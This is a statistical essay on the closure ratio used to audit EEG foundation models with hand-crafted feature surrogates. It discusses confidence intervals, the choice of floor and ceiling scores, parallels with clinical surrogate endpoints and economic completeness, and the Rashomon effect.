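With hundreds of columns, even a logistic regression is no longer usefully transparent. Using all 328 columns to distinguish five sleep stages takes 1,640 weights, plus a constant for each stage. Many of the columns are also near-duplicates, such as the mean and the median of alpha power across electrodes. If the regression gives one of them a weight of 5 and the other −4.8, the pair acts much like a single column with a weight of 0.2, so either weight alone would mislead a reader. The audit's smallest surrogate uses only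 six features, but those features still expand to between 16 and 32 columns under the column rules.

Such a model is easier to understand if the contributions of all the columns that belong to one feature are added together. This gives at most 63 numbers per class for each recording. Dropping features also helps. When the auditors kept at most five features from each of the six families, the ratios changed by only a few percentage points. That version has at most 30 features, though these could still take up to 175 columns.

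### The EEG results

Each cell of the table gives the closure ratio, followed by the scores of the floor, the surrogate and the full model. The surrogates use only the features that passed the audit's erasure test.

| Task | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (AUC) | 0.974 (0.477, 0.984, 0.998) | 0.995 (0.523, 0.985, 0.987) | 1.012 (0.516, 0.989, 0.984) |
| Sleep staging (macro-F1) | 0.915 (0.191, 0.741, 0.792) | 0.959 (0.179, 0.754, 0.779) | 0.951 (0.190, 0.750, 0.778) |
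| Seizure detection (AUC) | 0.688 (0.512, 0.817, 0.955) | 0.874 (0.488, 0.864, 0.918) | 0.872 (0.504, 0.840, 0.889) |
| Seizure type (macro-F1) | 0.527 (0.268, 0.618, 0.932) | 0.685 (0.231, 0.597, 0.766) | 0.770 (0.398, 0.630, 0.700) |
| Stress (AUC) | 0.680 (0.481, 0.693, 0.794) | 0.547 (0.530, 0.723, 0.884) | 0.451 (0.515, 0.644, 0.800) |

For CSBrain on depression, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.984 - 0.477}{0.998 - 0.477} = \frac{0.507}{0.521} \approx 0.97$$

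Ratios recomputed from these rounded scores can differ from the published ones by up to 0.003. The 15 ratios average 0.793 and range from 0.451 for LaBraM on stress to 1.012 for LaBraM on depression.

The highest ratio exceeds 1 because LaBraM's surrogate has an AUC of 0.989 on depression, while LaBraM has 0.984. The auditors attribute the difference of 0.005 to noise in the test set, which is plausible. But a surrogate can also be better than the model it is fitted to, since a pretrained network with a linear output layer may not make the best use of the data.

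The auditors were right to leave the value at 1.012 instead of capping it at 1, because capping only the high values would bias an average downwards.

The ratio can also look normal when it is meaningless. Suppose the floor is 0.52, the full model scores 0.50 and the surrogate scores 0.49. Both scores are below the floor, so the ratio is −0.03/−0.02 = 1.5, even though neither classifier has learned anything. The auditors add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but that doesn't help when the denominator is small and noisy.

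### How uncertain the ratio is

A different group of test patients would give different scores and a different ratio. Write the ratio as C = N/D, where N is the surrogate's advantage over the floor and D is the full model's. If sampling error shifts these by small amounts δN and δD, the ratio shifts by about (δN − C·δD)/D. Squaring this and averaging over possible test sets gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N) + C^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D) - 2C\,\mathrm{Cov}(N,D)}{D^2}$$

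This approximation is known as the delta method. For LaBraM on seizure type, D = 0.700 − 0.398 = 0.302 and C = 0.77. The auditors give no standard errors for these differences, so we assume 0.05 for each and a correlation of 0.5, which makes the covariance 0.00125. The numerator is 0.0025 + 0.00148 − 0.00193 = 0.00206. Its square root is 0.045, and dividing by 0.302 gives a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 1.06, so under these assumptions the features might recover anywhere from about half of the model's advantage to all of it.

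The assumed correlation is reasonable because N and D both subtract the same floor. If the errors in the three scores were independent and equally large, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The surrogate and the full model also classify the same recordings, which usually raises the correlation further. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be only 0.075, compared with 0.21 if the correlation were ignored.

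The delta method always produces a symmetric interval, which becomes misleading when D is small compared with its own error. Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, instead tests every candidate value c of the ratio. If the true ratio is c, then N − cD should be zero apart from sampling error, so the interval contains every c for which

$$\frac{\lvert N - cD\rvert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(N) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(N,D) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}} \le 1.96$$

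In the seizure-type example, Fieller's interval is 0.49 to 1.11, close to the delta method's. If the full model had beaten the floor by only 0.12, with the same ratio and standard errors, the delta method would give 0.03 to 1.51 and Fieller's would give −0.08 to 2.70. If this margin, D, were below 0.098, it would no longer differ significantly from zero, and Fieller's interval would be unbounded.

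An unbounded interval accurately describes the data, though it is awkward to publish. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, cites proofs that any method that never gives unbounded intervals for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In Franz's simulations, the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap worked well when the denominator's standard error was less than a third of its value. For larger standard errors, Franz recommends Fieller's method or a bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio.

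When the denominator is safely large, a paired bootstrap is often most convenient. Each round scores the floor, the surrogate and the full model on the same resampled test set and computes the ratio, so the interval accounts for the correlations between the scores. The bootstrap also needs no variance formula for macro-F1, and it works better than a symmetric interval for AUCs such as 0.998, which are close to the maximum of 1.

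### Resampling patients

The bootstrap should resample patients, keeping all of each patient's recording windows, because windows from one person share a skull, a medication history and often a single electrode placement. *CSBrain* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, lists 51,307 ten-second windows in the Siena seizure-detection dataset, but they come from only 14 people. The audit's test set has 14,252 rows, so it includes about four people if they were split in the same proportions as the rows.

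Correlation between windows from the same person can greatly reduce precision. For a simple average over groups of m windows each, n windows give about the same precision as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is that correlation. With four people and r = 0.05, the 14,252 windows are equivalent to about 80 independent ones. AUC isn't a simple average, so this is only a rough guide. Resampling windows measures how much the score would vary across other recordings of the same four people, but a clinician wants to know how much it would vary across other patients.

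With only four people to draw from, there are just 35 distinct resamples, too few for a reliable interval. It would be better to rotate which people are in the test set and refit the surrogate and the full model's output layer each time. This would also capture variation due to the training data, which a bootstrap of the test set leaves out. In the depression task, where each person has one diagnosis, a researcher should draw the depressed and healthy people separately so that every resample contains both groups.

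The auditors publish no interval for any closure ratio, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the difference between 0.547 and 0.451 on stress is larger than chance would produce.

### The same ratio in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have studied a very similar ratio since the early 1990s. A trial may need many years to show whether a drug prevents heart attacks, so researchers look for an earlier measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, that could stand in for the final outcome. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating the share of the drug's effect that the surrogate endpoint explains:

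$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\tau_a}{\tau}$$

Here τ is the drug's effect on the outcome, and τₐ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate endpoint. The closure ratio has the same form. It is 1 minus a fraction whose numerator is the gap between the full model and the surrogate, and whose denominator is the full model's advantage over the floor.

Freedman and colleagues tested the measure on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men. The drug changed the log-odds of heart disease by −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year reduced this to −0.131. Cholesterol explained about half of the effect, but the 95% interval for this proportion, from Fieller's method, ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The interval was wide because the denominator, the drug's unadjusted effect, was only 2.1 times its standard error and so barely distinguishable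 from zero.

Freedman and colleagues advised that the effect should be at least four times its standard error. Even an effect that large supports only modest claims. They considered a surrogate endpoint that explains the whole effect, and assumed a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted effects. With an effect of four standard errors, a trial would then have a 92% chance of showing that the endpoint explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters.

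The proportion explained can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when adjusting for the surrogate endpoint reverses the direction of the treatment effect, as Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) point out in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. The equivalent for closure is a surrogate that outscores the full model, reversing the sign of the gap between them. For example, in *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a generalised version of the proportion for viral load in an HIV trial rose from 0.18 to 1.12 between the second and sixth quarters after patients joined.

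Buyse and Molenberghs analysed a trial of 190 patients with an eye disease, in which the drug turned out to be harmful. They used loss of vision at six months as a surrogate for more severe loss at one year. The two were closely related, with an odds ratio of about 19, but the proportion explained was only 0.45, with an interval of −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75.

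Buyse and Molenberghs expect such imprecision to be the norm in medicine, because a trial that could precisely measure the drug's effect on the final outcome would have little need for a surrogate endpoint. Audits of neural networks are less prone to it, since the full model often beats the floor by a wide margin. But many audits have few patients, which can make their estimates imprecise too.

Correlation between the numerator and the denominator matters in both fields. In *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*, Freedman (2001) simulated trials in which the two were highly correlated, as they typically are, and found Fieller's intervals more reliable than the delta method's.

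The clinical ratio adjusts for the surrogate endpoint, which the treatment itself can change. *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis* explains that this kind of adjustment can introduce bias, because other factors may influence both the surrogate endpoint and the outcome. The closure ratio avoids this problem because it compares three scores that the researcher measures directly, without adjustment.

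Both ratios depend on the choice of scale. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a surrogate endpoint explains 50% of an effect measured in log-odds but 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds. CSBrain's depression result is just as sensitive to scale. The full model's AUC of 0.998 means that it puts 0.2% of pairs of one depressed and one healthy recording in the wrong order, while the surrogate gets 1.6% wrong, eight times as many. If each model's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, these AUCs correspond to group averages 4.07 and 3.03 standard deviations apart. Measured by this distance, with the floor converted the same way, the closure ratio is 0.75, compared with 0.97 on the AUC scale.

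### Averaging over tasks

The audit's headline figure of 79.3% is the average of 15 ratios, only one of which (LaBraM's 0.770 on seizure type) is within 0.05 of it. The median is 0.872. The task averages are 0.99 for depression, 0.94 for sleep staging, 0.81 for seizure detection, 0.66 for seizure type and 0.56 for stress. Replacing stress with a second task like depression would raise the headline figure even if the models and catalogue stayed the same. The 15 results also aren't independent, because the three models share the same five test sets.

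An average of ratios is unreliable when some denominators are small. Suppose that on one task the full model beats the floor by 0.40 and the surrogate by 0.32, a ratio of 0.8. On another, the full model beats the floor by only 0.02 and the surrogate by 0.03, a ratio of 1.5. The average ratio is 1.15, which suggests that the surrogate is better overall, although nearly all the evidence comes from the first task, where it is worse. Franz found in simulations that averaging individual ratios gave biased estimates that were much noisier than those from dividing the average numerator by the average denominator.

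Doing the latter here gives 0.35/0.42 = 0.83. For the EEG audit, the same calculation gives 0.81, close to the published 0.793, because none of the audit's denominators is tiny. But this method gives more weight to tasks where the full model has a larger advantage, and it adds differences in AUC to differences in macro-F1, which aren't in the same units. Averaging the two scores separately would avoid mixing them.

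Comparing models by their average ratio is also risky, because a higher task score can lower a model's ratio even if the model relies no more on unfamiliar features. CSBrain has the lowest average ratio, 0.76 compared with 0.81 for each of the other two, but it also has the highest average task score. On seizure type, the surrogates for CSBrain and LaBraM have nearly the same macro-F1, 0.618 and 0.630. Their ratios are 0.527 and 0.770 mainly because CSBrain itself scores 0.932 and LaBraM 0.700, though LaBraM's higher floor also affects the comparison.

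Similar ratios can also correspond to different practical losses. Three of the ratios lie between 0.680 and 0.688, but replacing the full model with its surrogate would lower AUC by 0.101 for CSBrain on stress and by 0.138 for CSBrain on seizure detection, and would lower macro-F1 by 0.169 for CBraMod on seizure type. Researchers should therefore report the floor, surrogate and full-model scores beside every ratio, as the auditors did, and add an interval and the number of people in the test set. With few patients or a small denominator, the data may support only the raw scores and their difference.

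## Choosing the ceiling and the floor

The closure ratio depends on its two reference scores as much as on the features. In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, a surrogate fitted to all 63 features has a macro-F1 of 0.630 on the seizure-type task (the TUSL dataset), whichever model is audited. But its closure ratio, recomputed from the published scores, ranges from 0.55 to 0.77 across the models.

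| Full model | Floor | Surrogate | Full model's score | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSBrain | 0.268 | 0.630 | 0.932 | 0.55 |
| CBraMod | 0.231 | 0.630 | 0.766 | 0.75 |
| LaBraM | 0.398 | 0.630 | 0.700 | 0.77 |

As with the selected features, LaBraM has the highest ratio mainly because it is worst at the task. If the floor were 0.25 for all three models, the ratios would be 0.56, 0.74 and 0.84.

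For small changes, the effect of each reference score follows from differentiating the ratio. If C is the closure ratio and D is the full model's advantage over the floor, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial\,\text{ceiling}} = -\frac{C}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial\,\text{floor}} = -\frac{1-C}{D}$$

For LaBraM in the table, C is 0.77 and D is 0.302. Raising the ceiling by 0.01 lowers the ratio by about 0.025, while raising the floor by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.008. The ratio is more sensitive to the ceiling when it is above 0.5 and to the floor when it is below.

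### Four possible ceilings

The first option is to freeze the pretrained network and train only the output layer. The ceiling then measures how well a simple classifier can perform using what the network learned in pretraining. The second is full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the network's weights on the task and is closer to how people would use the model in practice.

These two ceilings can differ widely. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested CBraMod on deciding which of two movements a person was imagining. Its AUC was at most 0.545 with the network frozen and 0.848 after full fine-tuning. A logistic regression on the power in five frequency bands had an AUC of about 0.74. With a floor of 0.5, its closure ratio would be above 5 against the frozen model and about 0.7 against the fine-tuned one.

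Fine-tuning doesn't always raise the ceiling. Jeon and colleagues used LUNA, another EEG foundation model, to detect Alzheimer's disease, with a test set of just four people. Its AUC was 0.905 with the network frozen but averaged only 0.663 after fine-tuning.

It isn't clear which of these ceilings the EEG audit used. According to its main text, the auditors loaded a "released fine-tuned checkpoint" for each task and froze it, which suggests that somebody had already fine-tuned the whole network. According to the appendix, they loaded the public checkpoints and trained only a linear output layer. The scores don't settle the question. On sleep staging, the audited models have a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.79. On part of the same dataset, *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracies of 0.57 for CBraMod and 0.56 for LaBraM when frozen, and 0.59 and 0.65 when fine-tuned.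 The audit's scores are much higher than all four, but the two studies used different metrics, data splits and amounts of training data.

A third option for the ceiling is the best score any method has reached, which puts all the models on the same scale. If we use the highest of the three full-model scores as the ceiling for each EEG task and average the three floors, the whole catalogue's mean closure ratio falls from 81.4% to about 74%. This ratio measures how far the known features are from the state of the art and no longer describes any particular network.

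The last option for the ceiling is the accuracy limit set by label errors. If experts mislabel 10% of cases at random in a two-class task, even a perfect classifier will match only 90% of the labels. Suppose guessing is 50% accurate, the surrogate is 80% accurate and the full model is 85% accurate. The surrogate's closure ratio is then 0.86 with the full model as the ceiling and 0.75 with the label-error limit as the ceiling.

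Researchers often estimate this limit from how often two experts agree, but this can underestimate it. Two experts who each independently mislabel 10% of cases agree only 82% of the time. The full model in this example would seem to beat the limit, even though a perfect classifier could score five points higher.

### Completeness in economics

Economists have a measure with the same form as the closure ratio and a ceiling of this last kind. People facing the same choice often choose differently, so even an excellent theory makes large errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore ask how much of the predictable variation a theory captures. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives their measure as

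$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting that people value a lottery ticket at its average payout. The best error is the irreducible error, which is the error of the best possible prediction rule. Suppose the naive rule has a mean squared error of 130, the theory has 70 and the best possible rule has 67. The theory removes 60 of the 63 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 60/63, or 0.95, even though its remaining error looks large.

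Cumulative Prospect Theory, a leading account of how people value risky options, is a real example. Fudenberg and colleagues found it 95% complete at predicting how people value lotteries, despite a mean squared error of 67.38. Of the models they tested of how people perceive randomness, the best was only 24% complete.

Estimating the best possible error is easiest when the same inputs recur. *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines the measure for a finite set of inputs. For example, if many people value each of 25 lotteries, the average valuation of each lottery is the best prediction under squared error, and the spread around those averages is irreducible. No two EEG recordings are identical, so researchers can't take such averages. They can use the error of a flexible machine-learning model instead, but if that model is poor, the theory will look more complete than it is, as the catalogue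 does when compared with LaBraM.

The irreducible error also depends on which measurements the prediction rule may use. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) contrasts planets with stock prices. Known measurements predict a planet's motion well, but past prices are only a small part of the information relevant to future prices. A better theory using the same measurements could therefore remove only part of a theory's error, and the rest is noise due to missing measurements.

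Fudenberg and colleagues use completeness to decide whether to improve a theory or look for new features, and an auditor can do the same by adding a second ceiling. Suppose the floor is an AUC of 0.50, a logistic regression on the catalogue reaches 0.75, the best flexible classifier on the same features reaches 0.82 and the full model reaches 0.90. The closure ratio is 0.25/0.40 = 0.63, but the regression's completeness, measured against the flexible classifier, is 0.25/0.32 = 0.78. The regression falls 0.15 short of the full model. Of that gap, 0.07 is due to how the regression combines the features, and the other 0.08 is beyond what the flexible classifier could extract from them.

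A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) introduces a companion measure called restrictiveness to detect this. Researchers generate random hypothetical data, fit the theory to them, and measure how much of the naive rule's error remains on average. If almost none remains, the theory is unrestrictive and its success on real data means little. A theory is most informative when it fits real data well but fits random data badly.

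In the seizure-type task, a logistic regression with 328 columns and 109 training rows can generally reproduce any labelling of those rows, so it is barely restrictive. Scoring it on separate test data stops this flexibility from raising its score directly. Restrictiveness matters more when the surrogate is fitted to the full model's outputs. Researchers could fit the same surrogate to the outputs of several untrained networks. If it reproduced those equally well, its success with the trained network would be little evidence of what that network had learned.

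*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes another limitation of completeness, which scores only the best-fitting version of a theory. Two theories with the same equation and permitted parameter values get the same score, even if one also predicts which values are likely. The closure ratio has the same limitation because the surrogate learns its weights from the training data. If a neurologist wrote down weights in advance and they worked equally well, that would be stronger evidence of understanding, but the ratio would be no higher.

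### Noise as the floor

The EEG audit's floor is a classifier trained on Gaussian noise, which estimates chance performance. The three floors for the seizure-type task range from 0.231 to 0.398, although they share a test set and differ only in the random numbers and the number of columns. If the three classes are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33, with a standard error of roughly 0.05 on 105 test rows. A single draw of noise is therefore a poor estimate of chance here.

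Researchers don't need to estimate the floor for AUC, because chance is exactly 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of the published 0.530 raises CBraMod's closure ratio on the stress task from 0.547 to 0.58. For macro-F1, they can average the scores from many noise draws, or keep the real features and shuffle the labels. Shuffling accounts for the class mix and the classifier's behaviour. In an eight-class emotion task, where uniform guessing scores about 0.125, Jeon and colleagues shuffled the training labels 500 times for each data split and got averages of 0.117 to 0.118.

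When there are few people, a single shuffle can be as misleading as a single draw of noise. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, shuffled the diagnoses of 65 people with Alzheimer's disease or no disease, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. Over 100 shuffles, the AUC averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.073. For a seizure-detection task, Zare shuffled the labels of the recording windows within each person, and the standard deviation was only 0.010.

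The EEG auditors also report a stricter comparison, which replaces the selected features with a random subset of the catalogue of the same size. According to the main text, this lowers the closure ratio by 0.05 to 0.15 for every model and task. That would mean most of the recovered performance doesn't depend on which of the 63 features the surrogate receives. But the claim can't be right for LaBraM's seizure detection, because the auditors selected all 63 features there, so a random subset of the same size would be identical. The appendix instead describes the check as a comparison with noise.

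### An untrained network as the floor

The floor can be an untrained copy of the full model, with the same architecture but random weights. Its representation can still be useful, because a network with random weights still filters and combines the signal, and a trained output layer can use the result. With this floor, the ratio measures how much of the benefit of pretraining the known features recover. The untrained copy serves a similar purpose to the random directions that researchers use as a control for learned features.

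Jeon and colleagues' sleep staging results show how much this can matter, where guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.20 and band power gives about 0.515.

| Frozen model | Untrained | Pretrained | Band power's closure from chance | Band power's closure from untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.461 | 0.596 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| LaBraM | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The closure ratios in the table are recomputed from the published scores. Band power seems to account for nearly all of LaBraM's performance, but LaBraM had most of its advantage over guessing before pretraining. The last column is less certain for LaBraM than for CBraMod because Jeon and colleagues found that two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, which is more than half of LaBraM's gain from pretraining.

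For three of the other four models, the untrained copy did better on sleep staging than the pretrained one, which makes the ratio meaningless.

This floor has to match the ceiling. If the ceiling is a frozen network, the floor should be a frozen untrained one. If the ceiling is fully fine-tuned, the floor should be the same architecture trained on the task from random weights.

### A known baseline as the floor

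The third kind of floor is a method the field already uses. The EEG auditors fitted a classifier to absolute power in the five standard frequency bands, which takes up 30 columns, but left its score out of the closure ratio. Putting it in as the floor gives these recomputed ratios for the surrogates on the selected features:

| Task | Band-power score | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
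| Depression | 0.981 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Sleep staging | 0.661 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Seizure detection | 0.881 | −0.86 | −0.46 | −5.1 |
| Seizure type | 0.693 | −0.31 | −1.32 | −9.0 |
| Stress | 0.686 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

The original ratios for CSBrain range from 0.53 to 0.97. The new ratios instead measure how much of the full model's advantage over a standard analysis the more elaborate features recover. A low new ratio doesn't mean that the model relies on unfamiliar features, because band power is itself a familiar feature and the new calculation excludes what band power explains.

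The most extreme values come from very small denominators. LaBraM beats band power by only 0.007 on seizure type and 0.008 on seizure detection, so rounding alone could change those ratios considerably. Its margin on depression is even smaller, at 0.003.

The negative values are more informative for CSBrain, which beats band power by 0.239 on seizure type and 0.074 on seizure detection. They mean that the surrogate did worse than band power's five simple features. The likely cause is overfitting under the audit's fixed, light penalty on large weights. Missing information can't explain the result, since even the surrogate with all 63 features, including those five, scores below band power on both tasks.

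Band power also does well against the original noise floor, recovering on its own an average of 81.6% of the full models' advantage, compared with 79.3% for the selected features and 81.4% for the whole catalogue. The larger catalogue helps with sleep staging, where it raises macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.752. Across the five tasks, however, the audit's headline result would have been about the same with only the five band-power features.

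### How high the EEG ceilings are

A high closure ratio means less if the full model is weak, and recent benchmarks suggest that many EEG foundation models are weak when frozen. Jeon and colleagues compared five public models and one of their own with two controls, band power and untrained copies of the models. They kept the data splits the same throughout and used validation data to choose which layer to read. The table gives the best result of each kind on four tasks.

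| Task | Score for guessing | Band power | Best untrained | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging (balanced accuracy) | 0.20 | 0.511–0.520 | 0.601 | 0.596 |
| Brain response to a target stimulus (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.589–0.594 | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| Emotion (macro-F1) | about 0.125 | 0.177–0.190 | 0.174 | 0.168 |
| Imagined movement (accuracy) | 0.25 | 0.514–0.516 | 0.379 | 0.370 |

Pretraining helped most in detecting the response to a target stimulus, a brief event that band power captures poorly. Band power beat every frozen model on emotion and imagined movement. The imagined-movement data clearly contained a usable signal, since EEGNet, a compact network trained from scratch, was 55.2% accurate on it.

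A programming error in Jeon and colleagues' model shows how a faulty full model can inflate closure. The filters in its first layer were supposed to cover 2 to 100 Hz, but a scaling mistake made all of them block nearly everything above 1 Hz. The model's balanced accuracy on sleep staging was only 0.366. With chance as the floor, band power would have a closure ratio of about 1.9 against this model, compared with 0.8 against CBraMod.

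If researchers try every layer and report the one with the best test score, the ceiling is instead too high. Jeon and colleagues found that this raised the ceiling by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the largest case. With a floor of 0.50, a surrogate at 0.70 and a true ceiling of 0.75, the average error would lower the closure ratio from 0.80 to 0.70. The EEG audit avoids this problem because its output layer always takes its input from the network's final layer.

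Jeon and colleagues fully fine-tuned each model from its pretrained weights and from random ones, on five datasets and with five random seeds. Pretraining helped on average in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, but the gain was more than twice its standard deviation across seeds in only five. For LaBraM on TUSL, pretraining lowered the score by 0.060 with one seed but raised it by 0.059 on average over five. A ceiling from a single training run can therefore be off by more than the difference between two models.

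Zare's study of five pretrained models includes the harder task of distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia in 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital. Simple hand-crafted features had an AUC of 0.734, while the frozen models ranged from 0.527 to 0.677. With 0.5 as the floor, the features' closure ratio would be 1.3 against the best model and 8.7 against the worst. In a separate comparison on these recordings, an untrained copy of the model REVE scored 0.667, compared with 0.570 for the pretrained version.

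Pretraining seemed to help REVE detect seizures in 23 children with epilepsy. The pretrained model had an AUC of 0.793, while untrained copies averaged 0.691. The best classifier on hand-crafted features reached 0.739, so its closure ratio is 0.82 if the floor is chance and 0.47 if the floor is the untrained network. The 95% interval for REVE's lead over that classifier ran from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points, so the data can't rule out that the hand-crafted features do just as well. These features may also have been at a disadvantage, because preprocessing had removed information about the signal's absolute strength.

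A model called BIOT scored highest on this seizure task, at 0.875, but its pretraining data included the same dataset, so Zare excluded it when judging whether pretrained knowledge transfers to new data. Using BIOT as the ceiling would lower the closure ratio from 0.82 to 0.64. The EEG audit may have a similar problem, since Lu and colleagues list both of its seizure datasets, TUSL and Siena, among LaBraM's pretraining data. LaBraM still scored lowest of the three audited models on both, so any benefit from this exposure was evidently small.

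Zare set four conditions for crediting a model's lead to pretraining: the model had to beat the stronger set of hand-crafted features, the lead had to be statistically reliable, the pretraining data couldn't overlap with the test data, and the model had to beat both an untrained copy and shuffled labels. None of the six tasks met all four conditions.

Lu and colleagues' results are more favourable to foundation models, provided that the models are fine-tuned. They tested ten models on 58 tasks and compared their average ranks with that of EEGConformer, a network designed for individual tasks. Five of the ten ranked above it when frozen, and seven did after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the largest difference on a task that involved identifying which of 40 flickering targets a person was looking at. REVE's balanced accuracy on this task rose from 5.6% when frozen to 67.4% when fine-tuned,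 where guessing would score 2.5%. A surrogate that scored 5% would have a closure ratio of 0.81 against the frozen model and 0.04 against the fine-tuned one.

*Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?*, a comparison presented at ICLR 2026, also found that frozen models with a linear output layer were consistently weak. Fine-tuned models did well when there was plenty of data from many people, but with little data they often failed to beat compact networks or even classical methods by a significant margin. The audit's stress and seizure-type tasks have little training data, so a foundation model's score on them may be well below what is achievable.

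## What a high closure ratio shows

In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, CBraMod has an AUC of 0.987 on the depression task, and a logistic regression on 53 hand-crafted features reaches 0.985, giving a closure ratio of 0.995. A weighted sum of these features therefore ranks the recordings in this test set about as well as CBraMod does.

That is a conclusion about the task, because CBraMod only supplies the score for the surrogate to match. Any other network with the same score would give the same ratio for the same features. The auditors caution that closure doesn't imply a complete explanation, which applies even to a ratio this high. They also caution that a feature the network uses need not reflect a biological mechanism.

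### Two cues, one score

Suppose that in a dataset, depressed people tend to have low alpha power, and their recordings tend to contain a 50 Hz hum because the clinic that treated most of them had a badly shielded amplifier. Half the recordings come from depressed people, and each property alone gives the right diagnosis in 90% of recordings. The two properties are independent among depressed people and among healthy people.

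The network responds only to the hum, and the surrogate receives only alpha power. Both are 90% accurate and guessing is 50% accurate, so the closure ratio is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 1. A clinician who reads the surrogate's weight learns that alpha power separates the groups, which is true, but learns nothing about the hum.

A network that used both cues would also be 90% accurate. The cues disagree in 18% of recordings, and when they do, each is equally likely to be right, so adding the second cue doesn't improve accuracy. The ratio is therefore 1 whether the network relies on the hum, on alpha power or on both.

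The difference matters when the network is used outside the original clinic. In a hospital where the hum is unrelated to the diagnosis, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the surrogate's stays at 90% if alpha power is still informative there.

Giving the surrogate only features that pass the audit's erasure test may not prevent this mistake, because erasing a feature can also remove whatever correlates with it. In this example, low alpha power and the hum have a correlation of 0.64.

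### Many models with the same score

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described the general problem, that many different models often have about the same minimum error. He named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting equations predict almost equally well. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations whose errors are within 1% of each other, although only one variable appears in more than one equation.

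Neural networks show the same effect. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. A surrogate that matched the test error of one would have matched that of the other 31 about equally well. According to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), the problem is worse in models with many more parameters, and better accuracy on held-out data hasn't removed it.

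Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of good models formally:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

Here 𝓕 is the collection of models under consideration, L̂ is a model's training error, f̂ is the model with the lowest training error, and θ is the extra error the researcher will accept. When the set of models with acceptable error is large, it probably contains some with other attractive properties, such as being simple enough to read.

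*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why. Noise in the outcomes makes models harder to tell apart, so more of them perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, it will include simple ones, because simple functions can closely approximate many complicated ones. Rudin expects this for noisy problems, such as predicting crime or illness, and less for problems where the input determines the answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph.

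On a noisy task, then, a high closure ratio is likely whatever the network does internally. A high ratio can also occur on a task with little noise. The depression task seems to have little, since every method does well on it. The three networks have AUCs between 0.984 and 0.998, and every surrogate in the audit scores between 0.981 and 0.989, including one with only five features. Semenova and colleagues treat similar scores from many methods as a sign that the set of good models may be large. The high closure on this task is therefore weak evidence about which features the networks use.

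### Whether screening for use matters

The audit allows a direct check of this point, because the auditors fitted surrogates to several selections from their catalogue. The table gives closure ratios recomputed from the published scores and averaged over the three networks. All the ratios use the published floors, which the auditors matched to the number of columns in the "used" set.

| Features given to the surrogate | Depression | Sleep staging | Seizure detection | Seizure type | Stress | Mean |
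|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five band powers | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.816 |
| Used (passed the erasure test) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.793 |
| Encoded | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.817 |
| Every family with a used feature | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.827 |
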